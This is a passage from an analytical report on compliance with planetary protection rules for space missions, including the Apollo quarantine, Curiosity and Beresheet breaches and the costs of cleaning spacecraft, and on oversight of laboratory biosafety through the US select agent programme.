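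The agency therefore has an internal enforcer of a kind. The three officials are more independent than a project manager who signs off her own work, because they do not have to deliver the rover on time. But they work for an organisation that wants the mission to fly, and no outside body has to confirm their decision. They can also grant waivers. A waiver may be sensible, for instance where heat would destroy an electronic unit and the team can control contamination another way. But it also allows a spacecraft to launch in formal compliance without meeting an original requirement.

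Timing weakens the check further. Good opportunities to launch to Mars come only about every 26 months, so a problem that an inspector finds at the launch site could delay a mission by more than two years, even if a week's cleaning would have fixed it two years earlier. The rules therefore work best when the officer is involved from the design stage, before refusal would cause such a long delay.

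### What the rules cost

Two studies have put the cost of planetary protection fairly low, though neither is an audit. It still has a reputation for being expensive. When ESA was planning its Mars programme in 2006, before either study, its member states discussed whether to attempt Category IV missions at all, and some of those involved objected to the cost.

Bearden and Mahr (2017), in *Cost of Planetary Protection Implementation*, reviewed NASA missions for the Aerospace Corporation, an American research organisation. They found six whose accounts had a cost marked as planetary protection, including Curiosity, InSight and the Europa Clipper orbiter. This cost was between 0.4 and 1.1% of the mission's total, and averaged 0.8%. They warn that the full cost is probably higher, because most of the money they could identify was recorded under systems engineering, and the teams that built individual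 components probably had costs of their own. If an engineer chose a more expensive adhesive because it could survive the oven used to kill microbes, the extra expense might never be recorded as planetary protection.

For comparison, Bearden and Mahr also cite older estimates of 1% for a Category IVa lander, 5% for a Category IVb lander and, in one case, 10%. The 10% figure is of little use for judging what a modern lander would cost because it is unclear which mission it describes.

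Sinibaldi's study covers ESA missions in all five categories. He interviewed mission teams and studied their records, then estimated the cost of facilities, staff, consumables and design changes. For JUICE, a spacecraft on its way to Jupiter's moons, tasks done purely for planetary protection came to well below 1% of the total. Developing and validating the computer models took an extra 0.8 of a full-time post. Most of the measures to keep JUICE from contaminating a moon were also needed to keep it working in Jupiter's radiation, so he did not count them as extra.

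He puts the cost for Mars landers at up to or around 5%. *Beagle 2*, Europe's first Mars lander, may have been an exception, since its facilities alone perhaps accounted for 10 to 15%. The cleanroom built for *Beagle 2* later proved too small for the ExoMars rover, and ESA's partners decommissioned the room.

Nobody outside ESA can check these percentages, because contracts with the companies that built the spacecraft prevented Sinibaldi from publishing absolute costs. He also acknowledges that information on the older missions was hard to find and that some costs were hidden. ESA names him as its planetary protection officer, so he is assessing rules that he also applies. His conclusion that the rules are affordable may well be right, but a check by an independent accountant with access to the contracts would make it much more convincing.

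The ESA and NASA figures are closer than they look. Sinibaldi tried to include cleanrooms and the development of new methods, whereas Bearden and Mahr could use only the spending that NASA's accounts had labelled as planetary protection. More than half of ESA's cost for landers went on those fixed investments. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lander costs €1 billion, including €50 million for planetary protection, and that €30 million of that pays for a cleanroom and new methods. A second lander that can reuse them would need only €20 million for planetary protection. An agency that has already paid for the facilities therefore saves much less by skimping on planetary protection than a newcomer would.

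Both studies are also biased because they look only at missions that agencies approved, so they miss any that planetary protection made too expensive. *An International Perspective on Planetary Protection Policies* (Cavanaugh, Trauberman and colleagues, 2020) reports one such case, a proposed Japanese Mars lander that lost an internal competition because of its high cost, which was partly due to planetary protection. The Japanese agency had estimated the cost of cleaning from NASA's experience. A cost of 5%, though small for a mission that flew, may be enough to rule out one that was already near its budget.

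### Six programmes under one policy

Cavanaugh and colleagues used published documents and interviews to compare the policies of Europe, Russia, China, Japan and the United Arab Emirates. All five claimed to follow COSPAR's guidelines and appeared to do so. But the researchers learned much more about policies than about cleanroom practice, particularly in China and Russia, where they had difficulty establishing how closely missions followed the guidelines.

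Europe, the United States and Japan rely on agency rules. NASA has had planetary protection policies since 1963 and has a planetary protection officer. The Japanese agency, JAXA, left planetary protection to individual projects until 2018, when it adopted an agency-wide policy. It based its standards on ESA's, which it considered simpler than NASA's and better suited to a smaller organisation. Japan has no national law on planetary protection, so JAXA's policy covers only JAXA's missions.

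Russia has the reverse arrangement, with general legal duties but no specific planetary protection policy. A 1993 law prohibits harmful contamination of space, and licence applicants must document that their missions are safe. A team of experts at the Russian Academy of Sciences deals with COSPAR. For Phobos-Grunt, a 2011 mission to one of Mars's moons, Russian researchers reported no more than 500,000 spores in total and 500 per square metre. The spacecraft failed in Earth orbit and was destroyed on re-entry, so the researchers' report is the only evidence for these figures.

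Cavanaugh and colleagues found no Chinese space law and no departmental regulation on planetary protection. The Chinese orbiter Yinghuo-1 travelled with Phobos-Grunt, and one interviewee from another country's agency recalled that China had not been very cooperative about accepting the category that scientists proposed through COSPAR. Other interviews suggested that relations had improved since then, and COSPAR now lists a member from China's space agency on its planetary protection panel, along with members from eleven other agencies. Panel membership gives China a say in the rules without giving other agencies access to Chinese cleanrooms.

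The Emirates had no national planetary protection policy or office, but their Hope orbiter, which left for Mars in July 2020, appears to have gone through more outside review than the Russian or Chinese missions in the comparison. The University of Colorado laboratory that helped build it worked directly with COSPAR and used ESA's rules as a reference. NASA had to approve the mission because it planned to communicate through NASA's antenna network. Someone involved in the mission said it also needed JAXA's approval because the rocket was Japanese, but a JAXA scientist said that the American review and COSPAR's approval reportedly made Japanese approval unnecessary.

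NASA's review of Hope also shows how a check of this kind can come too late. NASA changed its planetary protection officer during the planning, and the requirements changed too. Approval came a year after engineers could no longer alter the spacecraft. The team satisfied the new officer with further reports, but if the officer had wanted a cleaner or different spacecraft, NASA would have had to either give way or block the mission.

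Scientists in another country can check a risk model more easily than a swab count, because they can examine the model themselves but must rely on the people who took the swabs for the count. To bring soil back from the Martian moon Phobos without strict containment, JAXA had to show that the chance of returning a living organism was below one in a million. It modelled how meteorite impacts might have thrown microbes from Mars to Phobos and estimated the probability at about one in 100 million. A joint American and European study then confirmed that the mission did not need containment.

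### Why agencies seem to comply

The National Academies concluded in 2018 that no serious disputes had arisen over the treaty's planetary protection provisions. That is encouraging, but agencies can't see into one another's cleanrooms, so they have little basis for disputes. The good record could have several explanations, which apply to different missions.

Missions that look for life have the strongest self-interest in complying. If *Rosalind Franklin* carried bacteria from Turin to Mars and then detected them, ESA would have spent a fortune on a false positive. COSPAR warns that such a result could also make the rules for all later missions needlessly strict. The mission bears the loss from a false positive even if nobody learns that a technician skipped a step, so that loss is part of s in the deterrence inequality. Sinibaldi notes that *Beagle 2*, *Rosalind Franklin* and the comet mission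 *Rosetta* needed clean assembly for their own science anyway.

The history of the limits fits this explanation. In 1992 American advisers recommended that only landers with life-detection experiments be sterilised to the Viking standard, and that ordinary cleaning would do for the others. NASA accepted the advice and COSPAR followed in 1994. The rules thus became least demanding for the landers whose results were least at risk from their own microbes.

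Self-interest explains less about those other landers. A weather station on Mars works just as well with a few million spores on it, and the harm would fall on some later mission, perhaps another country's. *Schiaparelli* was such a lander, since its main purpose was to test landing technology. ESA nonetheless baked most of its equipment, apart from the electronics, and ran the full programme of tests. This apparently brought no immediate reward, but ESA was also preparing to send a life-seeking rover under the same programme, so it had its own reasons to keep Mars clean and train its staff. An agency that cleaned a lander thoroughly with no plans to go back would be better evidence of compliance without self-interest.

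Space agencies have some reason to follow the rules because they depend on each other for equipment and missions. NASA requires foreign agencies that use its assets to follow COSPAR's guidance, and the National Academies describe this requirement as actually enforcing the guidance. ESA likewise applies its policy to other organisations' contributions to its missions, and when a partner leads, it checks that the partner's categories are consistent with COSPAR's. An agency can refuse to provide an antenna or an instrument without proving that anyone broke a rule. The applicant has to produce the evidence, so the agency doesn't have to detect a hidden breach. But this pressure doesn't apply to an agency that supplies its own rocket, antennas and instruments. It therefore explains compliance by newcomers such as the Emirates much better than compliance by NASA.

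NASA's own compliance is easier to explain, because practically all of COSPAR's substantive guidelines began as NASA science and policy. NASA adopted policies for the Moon, Mars and Venus in 1963, and COSPAR followed in 1964. COSPAR followed again when NASA changed its approach in the 1980s. The international policy has therefore mostly required NASA to do what it had already decided to do. Agencies that joined later had to change more, since they had to build cleanrooms to specifications set by others.

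The agencies probably found it easier to agree because there were few of them. The National Academies name the limited number of countries involved as one reason for the lack of conflict, along with American leadership and the absence of both astronauts beyond the Moon and private missions that raised these concerns. The specialists in this small field also know one another. Sinibaldi reviews ESA's missions, sits on the COSPAR panel that maintains the policy, and helped to write the handbook on verifying compliance. This overlap makes misunderstandings less likely and may strengthen a professional norm, since a planetary protection officer who approved a badly contaminated lander would have to face colleagues who care about the subject. It also means that most of the people best placed to criticise the system help to run it.

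Each of these motives is more likely to secure compliance because cleaning costs little. If it took half of a lander's budget, agencies would probably not pay for it out of concern for another country's future experiment. At around 5%, mostly for facilities that an agency can use again, a modest interest in clean science or a colleague's good opinion may be enough. The rules should therefore be weakest where an operator has no interest in searching for life, needs nothing from NASA or ESA and has yet to pay for its first cleanroom. Some private companies fit this description better than any established agency does.

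## When have planetary protection rules been broken?

A private organisation hid animals aboard a Moon lander in 2019. NASA has also had trouble following its own rules, beginning with the return of the first astronauts from the Moon.

### The Apollo 11 quarantine

Before the 1969 landing, officials worried that the Moon might harbour microbes that could spread on Earth. NASA therefore planned to quarantine the people, instruments, samples and vehicles that came into contact with lunar material, according to History News Network's *Science Historian*. The chronology in the National Academies' *The Quarantine and Certification of Martian Samples* (2002) shows that representatives of NASA and the Public Health Service met in July 1965 and recommended building a special laboratory only if NASA took responsibility for keeping the astronauts and everything they brought back behind biological barriers.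 NASA later spent tens of millions of dollars on the Lunar Receiving Laboratory in Houston.

Apollo 11's containment failed before the astronauts reached quarantine. The capsule vented on the way down, which could have released microbes into the air, and it was then opened in the Pacific. IFLScience's *After returning from the Moon, the Apollo 11 crew quarantined* summarises this account by Degroot (2023), an environmental historian at Georgetown University. John Rummel, a former NASA planetary protection officer, said that if the Moon had harboured organisms that could reproduce in the ocean, "we would have been toast".

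The laboratory also leaked. According to the Deccan Herald's *Cosmic luck*, inspections and tests found glove boxes and sterilising ovens that cracked, leaked or flooded. It reports that 24 workers had to be quarantined in the weeks after the crew returned because the equipment had failed to protect them from lunar material. Space.com's *The Apollo moon landing was real, but NASA's quarantine procedure was not* also describes a containment failure, but reports that the 24 were exposed while helping the astronauts out.

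NASA officials knew that the laboratory was imperfect but kept telling the public that they could protect the planet. Degroot writes that the failures were "largely hidden from the public", and his full account appeared 54 years after the mission. He concludes that the quarantine "looked like a success only because it was not needed". NASA also quarantined the crews of Apollo 12 and 14, then dropped the requirement because it had found no life in the samples.

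Only some of these failures were breaches. Opening the hatch at sea was part of NASA's recovery plan, but the plan itself was inadequate. The leaking glove boxes were breaches because they fell short of the containment that the laboratory was supposed to provide. An inspector checking only for compliance would have caught the leaks but approved the hatch opening, even though it may have been more dangerous.

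### The Curiosity drill bits

The Curiosity rover left for Mars on 26 November 2011 with three bits for drilling into rock. Engineers had sterilised the bits and sealed them in a box that was to stay shut until the rover landed. The Los Angeles Times' *If the Mars rover finds water, it could be H2 ... uh oh!* (2012) explains that the rules required every part that would touch the surface, including all six wheels, to be sterilised, so that the rover could explore any ice or water it found.

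About six months before launch, engineers opened the box and mounted one bit in the drill. They feared that a rough landing would damage the mechanism, and a bit already in place would at least let the rover drill. They did the work in very clean conditions, but they opened the box without first involving the planetary protection officer, Catharine Conley, as NASA's procedures required them to do.

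Accounts differ on how late Conley learned of the deviation. Scientific American's *NASA's Mars Rover Curiosity Had Planetary Protection Slipup*, published after the launch in 2011, quotes her as saying that the team had asked for permission to deviate from its plan only "several months ago". The Los Angeles Times says that she found out shortly before the launch, too late to fix it. On 1 November, less than four weeks before launch, she had the mission reclassified into a category that allowed it to touch Mars only where there was no ice or water.

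Whether this counts as a breach depends on the rule. In September 2012 Conley told the Los Angeles Times that the engineers "shouldn't have done it without telling me". That same week, in the Science Friday radio interview *Mars Rover May Be Contaminated with Earth Microbes* (2012), she said that the rover had not violated any planetary protection requirements. Both statements are correct. The engineers broke the rule about consulting her, but the rover met the cleanliness rule that applied at launch because NASA had changed the category to fit what the engineers had already done.

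In return, NASA gave up the option of drilling into ice, which the rover's new category did not allow. Rummel joked that if Curiosity found any, the team would probably be told to turn around. Conley said that she would convene a panel of scientists, and that the rover could still study ice from a distance with its laser. David Lavery, a NASA programme executive, defended the engineers' decision as a calculated risk, since ice near the surface at the landing site was unlikely and a rover that couldn't drill at all would have been a serious loss. He may well have been right, but the engineers made that judgement without involving the one official whose job was to weigh the risk of contamination.

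The rover's total spore count would not have revealed the problem. *The Evolution of Planetary Protection Implementation on Mars Landed Missions* (Kazarians, Benardini and colleagues, 2017) gives a total of 278,000 spores, against a limit of 500,000, and an average of 22 per square metre, against a limit of 300. A spacecraft can pass both tests comfortably while carrying an unsterile drill bit, the part most likely to carry microbes below the surface.

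Kazarians and colleagues, most of whom worked at the NASA laboratory that built the rover, blame the late change of category partly on the lack of a formal process for passing requirements down to engineers. Planetary protection rules were often only in separate planning documents, which hardware engineers had to find and read for themselves. The laboratory has since put the rules into the same tracking system as a mission's other requirements, and anyone who wants to change one must make the case to a review board. This is a sensible way to prevent misunderstandings, but it would do less to stop an engineer who understood the rule and expected the board to refuse a change. Kazarians and colleagues call the new approach an "overwhelming success" on InSight, the first mission to use it, but InSight had not yet launched when their paper appeared.

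### The tardigrades on Beresheet

Beresheet was a lunar lander built for SpaceIL, a private Israeli organisation. One of its payloads, the "Lunar Library", came from the Arch Mission Foundation, which wants to store a backup of human knowledge off Earth. According to Physics World, the library contained a 30-million-page archive on a tiny disc, DNA from human hair and blood, and tardigrades, which are microscopic animals known for surviving extreme conditions.

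Planetary protection rules for the Moon mostly require documentation. TechSpot's *Failed Israeli lunar lander Beresheet had a secret biological payload* notes that sending organisms there did not break international guidelines, but someone was supposed to be told about them. The foundation declared the archive but not the biological material in it. Its co-founder Nova Spivack had planned to send such material on a later mission, but changed his mind a few weeks before the archive was due. "We didn't tell them we were putting life in this thing," he said, explaining that space agencies dislike last-minute changes. SpaceIL did not know, and TechSpot reports that no governing body did either. Because Beresheet flew on an American rocket, that would include the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American commercial launches and reviews what they carry.

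The lander crashed in April 2019, and the story came out that August. Spivack had intended to announce the tardigrades after a successful landing. He did disclose the breach himself, but an article quoted by Super Punch (2019) suggests that the world might never have heard of them if a reporter for *Wired* had not been looking into the subject.

Spivack also said there was no risk of contamination outside the payload, because it was sealed. This is probably true, and the Moon is a poor place for anything to grow. However, the only assurance that the payload was sealed came from Spivack, who had just admitted to concealing what was in it. The disclosure set off what The Space Review's *The curious case of the transgressing tardigrades (part 3)* calls a space law controversy.

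The Beresheet mission shows a weakness in one of the more promising ways to secure compliance without an enforcer, which is for agencies to withhold help from missions that don't follow the rules. NASA had some leverage over SpaceIL because it had supplied an instrument for the lander and agreed to help with its communications. But even a fully cooperative SpaceIL could not have reported the tardigrades on board, because its supplier had deceived it.

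### The Mars 2020 disclosures

The Mars 2020 mission landed the rover *Perseverance* on Mars in February 2021 to collect rock samples that a later mission might bring to Earth. Its team had to meet the usual spore limits and keep the sampling equipment clean enough for scientists to trust what they found in the samples. Kazarians and colleagues describe the planned precautions, including a barrier to restrict the flow of particles and covers for the most sensitive hardware. The team would also make a genetic inventory of possible contaminants, so that researchers who later found signs of life could check whether those signs came from Earth.

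The rover easily met its spore limits, according to the mission's own figures. Cooper, Chen and colleagues report in *Planetary Protection Implementation and Verification Approach for the Mars 2020 Mission* a total of 373,000 spores, about 25% below the limit. The hardware that landed carried 38,600, 87% below its own limit.

A former planetary protection officer nevertheless took allegations about the mission to the US Office of Special Counsel, an independent federal agency that receives disclosures from government whistleblowers. NASA responded to the allegations, and the Special Counsel issued a determination in September 2023.

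The whistleblower law limits what such a determination can establish. If the office thinks a disclosure is substantially likely to reveal wrongdoing, it sends the disclosure to the head of the relevant agency, which then investigates itself. The whistleblower may comment on the agency's report. The Special Counsel then decides whether the report contains what the law requires and whether its findings appear reasonable, and sends the file to the President and Congress. The office does not swab spacecraft or recount colonies itself. Any finding about the cleanliness of *Perseverance* would therefore be NASA's, even if the Special Counsel accepted it, and the officer's claims remain allegations unless NASA's investigation or other evidence confirmed them.

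This procedure still gives an insider some leverage. Once the office refers a disclosure, the agency's officials have to reply in writing to someone outside the agency, knowing that the person who made the disclosure will read the reply.

### Deadlines, reviewers and insiders

Several of these cases involved time pressure, though it did not cause all the breaches. Apollo had President Kennedy's deadline of landing on the Moon by the end of the 1960s. Spivack kept quiet because he had changed his plans at the last minute and expected a refusal. Curiosity's engineers opened the box to improve reliability, with half a year to spare. The schedule mattered later, when Conley found out, because by then her practical options were to change the mission's category or delay a rover that was already two years late.

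NASA ran the Apollo quarantine and also wanted the Apollo missions to go ahead. Conley had a good deal of independence from the Curiosity project, but she and the project's engineers ultimately answered to the same agency. As an insider, she could enter cleanrooms and take samples from spacecraft herself, which no foreign inspector can do. That access didn't help on Curiosity because she didn't know that anyone had opened the box.

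Outsiders learned about these cases mostly from insiders or the records they left. Degroot drew on NASA's own inspections, the Curiosity team eventually reported itself to Conley, and Spivack talked to the press. No foreign agency, swab or satellite detected any of the breaches. This could mean that insiders are a good safeguard, or equally that breaches stay unknown when no insider mentions them. These four cases do not indicate how many others remain unknown.

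### Who supervises a private mission?

The Outer Space Treaty requires the United States to supervise private missions, but it supervises only part of each mission. The FAA licenses the launch and any return to Earth, and other agencies license the use of radio frequencies and the imaging of Earth from orbit. A company could comply with all of these licences and land on the Moon or Mars without NASA's involvement, and no one would have clear authority over how clean its lander is or what it does there.

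The FAA's review of payloads before launch provides some oversight, because it can stop a payload that would conflict with US international obligations. But the review depends heavily on what the applicant declares, and it ends before the mission's main work begins.

The US government has known for years that it has not designated an agency to authorise and supervise commercial missions with no connection to NASA. After it issued a new National Space Policy in 2020, the White House published a strategy for carrying out the policy's direction on planetary protection, as SpaceRef's *National Space Council Releases Strategy on Planetary Protection* reports, but the strategy did not close this gap. When the National Academies reviewed the spore limits for Mars in 2021, they confined their findings to missions for which NASA has responsibility. According to SpaceRef, they said that the government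 still needed to designate an agency for the commercial missions.

An executive order of August 2025 took up the problem again by directing the Commerce Department to propose a process for authorising space activities that the treaty covers but existing regulations do not clearly govern. The order's stated aim was to help the commercial space industry compete, so speed was a large part of the purpose. A proposed process gives nobody the power to refuse a mission until the government adopts it, and officials with that power would still need a way to learn about undeclared cargo. Such a process would not have stopped the tardigrades from flying in 2019, because SpaceIL did not know about them and so could not have declared them.

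### Why bringing samples back from Mars is harder

Bringing samples back from Mars would again put people in the position NASA was in in 1969. *Defending against hypothetical moon life during Apollo 11* describes Apollo 11 as the first "restricted Earth return", the modern term for a mission whose samples might not be sterile and harmless. According to a NASA presentation, NASA and the European Space Agency planned to return 10 to 26 of the samples that *Perseverance* is collecting. Congress withdrew its support for that programme in its existing form in early 2026. China plans to launch its own Mars sample-return mission, Tianwen-3, around 2028.

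A mission that brings Martian samples to Earth differs from a lander most obviously in who would suffer from a failure. An agency that skimps on cleaning a lander that looks for life could ruin its own experiment. An escaped Martian organism, however unlikely, could harm people who had no say in the mission, and the agency's own losses would be a small part of the total. Self-interest is therefore a weaker guarantee of compliance for sample return than for such a lander.

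The timing is also worse for sample returns. An officer who finds a problem with a lander can, in principle, stop the launch. In a sample return, the most important steps come years after launch, when a machine must seal the container in space and the capsule must survive its landing. If the seal looks doubtful, the agency can send the capsule past the Earth and lose the samples, or land it and hope the seal holds. The people who decide will have spent many years and billions of dollars getting the samples that far.

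A laboratory receiving samples from Mars must contain any Martian organisms and keep Earth's microbes out. Scott Hubbard, a former head of NASA's Mars programme, said in a 2011 SPACE.com article republished by Scientific American that scientists would treat the samples as highly infectious until they had shown otherwise, and that estimates for a receiving facility ran as high as $300 million. Sterilising everything on arrival would be safer, but it could destroy the evidence of life that the mission was meant to find. Contamination from Earth is also a risk. After Apollo astronauts brought back a camera from an old lunar probe, researchers reported finding bacteria on it. Conley told Science Friday that the bacteria probably got there after the camera's return, since the people taking the samples wore short sleeves and poor masks, and somebody had just breathed on the spot where the bacteria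 were found. The same mistake with a Martian rock could lead researchers to report bacteria from Earth as alien life.

Some of the pressures of 1969 no longer apply. The National Academies noted in 2002 that a Mars quarantine would not have to look after astronauts or treat them as possible carriers. NASA would also already be familiar with planetary protection, and it would not be working to Kennedy's deadline. The absence of that deadline is less reassuring than it was, because a space agency that wants to bring back the first Martian rocks before a rival does is also under time pressure.

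The agencies would also learn very little from experience about how safe they were. If Mars is lifeless, as the Moon was, a leaking laboratory will do no more harm than a perfect one. An agency could then break its containment rules on every mission for decades and see no ill effects. Only equipment tests, run by people free to publish bad results, would show whether a laboratory leaked. NASA had bad test results in 1969 and kept them largely to itself.

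## How well are laboratory biosafety rules followed?

Biosafety rules have a much longer record of accidents and inspections than planetary protection rules, because staff in thousands of laboratories make choices about safety every working day. These laboratories handle microbes known to cause disease, whereas a laboratory for Martian samples would guard against microbes that may not exist. The biosafety record still has large gaps.

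### The four biosafety levels

Most countries describe laboratory precautions in terms of four biosafety levels (BSL). A level describes a room and how people work in it.

| Level | Typical microbes | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Those not known to make healthy adults ill | Basic good practice, such as washing hands and not eating in the laboratory |
| BSL-2 | Those that cause moderate disease, such as *Salmonella* | Restricted access, specific training, ventilated cabinets for work that might create splashes or droplets |
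| BSL-3 | Those that can cause serious disease when people breathe them in, such as tuberculosis | Controlled entry, air that flows inwards, cabinets for all open work |
| BSL-4 | Those that often kill and have no reliable treatment, such as some relatives of Ebola | An isolated area, with full-body suits or sealed cabinets |

Choosing the right biosafety level (BSL) depends on knowing what a sample contains. A hospital technician who receives a blood sample from a feverish patient will normally handle it at BSL-2, and may learn only later that it contained a pathogen that should be handled at BSL-3.

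### Guidance, grant conditions and law

The United States has three main sets of biosafety rules, which *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (Kuiken, 2024) reviewed for Congress. They differ mostly in what happens to a laboratory that ignores them.

*Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, the manual that defines the four biosafety levels, is guidance published by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Departing from it is not an offence in itself, but other rules and many employers require laboratories to follow it.

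The NIH Guidelines date from the 1970s and cover research with genetically modified organisms and synthetic genetic material. Institutions that receive NIH support must follow them and can lose their grants if they don't. According to NIH (2026), each institution must register a biosafety committee and report significant accidents, illnesses and violations within 30 days. It must report some exposures immediately, including any potential exposure at BSL-3 or BSL-4.

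The Federal Select Agent Program sets legally binding rules for "select agents", a list of microbes and toxins that could severely threaten people, animals or crops, such as anthrax, Ebola and foot-and-mouth virus. CDC runs the programme with the agriculture department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS). Any organisation that wants to keep a select agent must register and accept inspections, regardless of who funds its work, and the FBI checks the records of everyone who will have access. The 2002 law behind the programme set fines of up to $500,000 for an organisation, and possessing a select agent without registration can be a crime.

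Some laboratories fall outside both binding schemes. A private company that studies ordinary tuberculosis bacteria without NIH money is one example, because these bacteria are not select agents and the NIH Guidelines do not cover microbes in their natural form. General workplace safety law still applies to the company.

NIH wants to narrow this gap. The draft policy in its *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend the rules to natural microbes that cause human disease. It would cover all such research at any institution that receives NIH money, including projects that NIH does not fund. Companies that receive no NIH money would still be exempt. NIH set a comment deadline of 19 October 2026, and the policy would take effect six months after the final version appears.

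### Britain and the World Health Organization

British law covers that company too, because it regulates employers rather than grant holders. Any employer must notify the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, before it first uses the more dangerous groups of microbes. HSE inspectors can order work to stop and can prosecute.

HSE's role grew after foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a research and vaccine site at Pirbright in Surrey in 2007 and infected cattle nearby. Investigators thought leaking drains were the most likely route. The agriculture department both licensed the site and paid for much of its research, and a review recommended giving the inspections to a more independent body. Staff at Pirbright also had little personal reason to worry about the drains, because foot-and-mouth disease hardly ever affects humans.

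The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes an international biosafety manual, but governments do not have to follow it. The 2020 edition encourages laboratories to assess the risk of each task instead of relying on the four fixed biosafety levels. WHO has no general right to inspect laboratories, but smallpox is an exception. By international agreement, only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, may hold the live virus, and WHO teams visit both about every two years.

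### From an inspection to a corrective plan

An American university registered to work with plague bacteria must normally renew its registration at least every three years, after inspectors examine all its registered rooms and records. Inspectors can also come at other times, with or without warning. Before a planned visit, the programme's online system gives the university the date and a preview of what the inspectors will assess.

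Most visits are narrower than a renewal inspection. The Federal Select Agent Program's 2024 annual report lists 141 of that year's 196 inspections as primarily verification visits, which cover the parts of a registration most likely to have problems. Inspectors often use these visits to check whether a laboratory has fixed earlier faults.

The inspectors grade each departure from the rules by severity. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions* classes an out-of-date list of approved staff as low-level, failing to carry out the laboratory's own annual inspection as moderate, and keeping a select agent in an unregistered room as serious. If a problem is dangerous enough, the programme can issue an immediate action letter, which may stop one activity or one researcher's work while the rest of the laboratory carries on.

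The programme aims to send its full report within 30 business days. The university then has to correct the faults and upload proof. If the faults are systemic and it can't fix them within 30 days, it can volunteer for a corrective action plan. The plan sets a completion date for each repair, and the university sends in progress reports. A university that neither fixes the faults nor joins a plan risks suspension or the loss of its registration. Under a full suspension, it may store its select agents but not work with them.

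The programme can also keep a closer watch on a laboratory with repeated problems, much as the regulator does in Harrington's model. It does not impose fines itself, so CDC and APHIS refer cases to investigators elsewhere in their departments, who decide whether to seek a penalty.

### What the programme reported for 2024

At the end of 2024 the programme had 230 registered organisations and 8,902 people approved to handle select agents. The 196 inspections averaged almost one per organisation, far more than the Norwegian factories received.

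Formal punishment was very rare. The programme suspended or revoked no registrations. It referred one organisation for a possible fine over its inventory and records, and notified the FBI of 14 security matters. Two organisations were in corrective action plans, one of them since 2020.

Registered and unregistered laboratories also filed nine reports of losses and 273 of releases. One lost item was found, and the programme put the other eight losses down to record-keeping problems, such as not noting that a sample had been used up. A "release" includes any exposure of a worker, even if nothing left the building. The programme judged that 231 of the releases had exposed someone. Laboratories provided health checks or treatment to 945 people, none of whom fell ill.

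The Federal Select Agent Program (2026) says it issued 164 final inspection reports in 2025 and sent 88% of them on time. A 43-day government shutdown caused nearly all the delays. There were two immediate action observations, compared with ten in 2024 according to APHIS. The fall is hard to interpret because the programme also issued fewer reports, and with numbers this small, a couple of bad laboratories could account for the difference.

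The headline figures for 2024 show no suspensions, but there were ten immediate actions that year, and the programme's own guide describes an immediate action as a limited suspension. In each case, inspectors had found a problem that they thought could not wait for the ordinary report.

The programme concludes that most registered organisations comply, "as evidenced by the small number of compliance issues identified in this report". But the annual report mainly gives counts of enforcement actions. It doesn't give the total number of breaches inspectors found, so a reader cannot tell how many a typical visit turned up. A small number of enforcement actions could mean that laboratories follow the rules or that the programme seldom punishes breaches.

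An internal CDC review gives some support to the second reading. The agency's director ordered the review in 2015, and CDC's *Division of Select Agents and Toxins* summarises it. The reviewers found that the programme's enforcement options were limited and hard to match to the seriousness of a violation, and that most violations ended in negotiated corrective action plans. Some laboratories also complained that inspectors differed in skill and approach. The severity grades came from this review, which recommended a trial of them.

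Only two organisations were in such plans in 2024. Serious problems may have become less common, or laboratories may now fix more of them within the 30 days, but the figures do not show which. Negotiation can be appropriate, since a laboratory with a broken ventilation system needs repairs more than a fine. But it does little to deter carelessness if laboratories that are caught only have to do what the rule already required.

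### What the figures leave out

Inspectors are good at finding lasting faults, such as an uncertified cabinet or a missing training record, which they can see months after the fault arose. They will usually miss brief breaches, such as a worker taking her mask off too early. With 196 inspections spread over 230 organisations, the average gap between visits is about 61 weeks. If each visit lasted a week, an organisation would have no inspector present for about 60 of those weeks.

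An accident at CDC itself in June 2014 shows how easily such a lapse escapes notice. Staff in a high-containment laboratory treated anthrax bacteria to kill them, then passed the material to colleagues in less protected laboratories without properly confirming that the treatment had worked. About a week later, somebody noticed bacteria growing on a plate from the experiment. If the plate had been thrown away on time, CDC might never have found out. It offered treatment to dozens of staff who might have breathed in live anthrax, though none of them fell ill. Its investigators found that the laboratory had no approved written plan for the work.

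While investigating, CDC's leaders also learned that another of its laboratories had sent out a flu sample contaminated with a dangerous bird flu strain. Staff at the laboratory had known for about six weeks. CDC helps to run the inspection programme, and if its own leaders were told that late, similar delays are probably not rare elsewhere.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, examined the programme in 2017, when it covered 276 laboratories. Zimmer reports in *Security Lapses in Handling of Deadly Pathogens* that the GAO found the programme "does not meet our key elements of effective oversight". One problem was that the programme lacked independence, because CDC and APHIS both run laboratories that it regulates. They had reduced the conflict by having APHIS inspect CDC's laboratories, but the inspectors still belonged to organisations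 with an interest in the results. The GAO also found that the programme had not formally assessed which activities were riskiest, so it could not be sure that its inspections concentrated on them.

Laboratories sometimes conceal infections. In 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, from a select agent. The law required the university to report the infection at once, but it did so only in 2007, after a small watchdog group, the Sunshine Project, had asked for its records. CDC then suspended the university's select agent work, and the university later agreed to pay $1 million. The programme can impose a heavy penalty when it has a clear case, but here an outsider found the evidence. A penalty this large may make other laboratories report promptly, or it may make them more afraid of the consequences of reporting.

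The select agent programme says that work with select agents in regulated laboratories has killed no laboratory workers since the programme began in 2003. This record is encouraging, but it does not count a University of Chicago researcher who died in 2009 after catching plague from a weakened strain he was studying. The strain was exempt from the select agent rules because scientists considered it harmless enough.

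Published counts of laboratory infections are even less complete. Blacksell and colleagues (2024), in a review in *The Lancet Microbe*, searched for reports from 2000 to 2021 and found 309 infections, eight of them fatal, and 16 escapes of pathogens. That is about 14 infections a year worldwide, a hardly believable total. Before a journal can report an infection, the worker has to realise that it came from the laboratory, the employer has to allow publication, and an editor has to find the case interesting. A stomach upset from *Salmonella* will rarely meet all these conditions, and is much less likely to do so than a death from a rare virus, so the reports probably exaggerate the proportion of infections that kill. The 309 cases also cannot be used to calculate an infection rate, because nobody knows how many hours of laboratory work were done over the same period.

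In the 2024 report, 190 of the 273 releases came from organisations that were not registered with the programme, and these organisations accounted for 876 of the 945 people who received health checks or treatment. They are mainly hospital and diagnostic laboratories that unexpectedly find a select agent in a patient's sample. They must report the discovery and then, unless they register, destroy the sample or hand it over.

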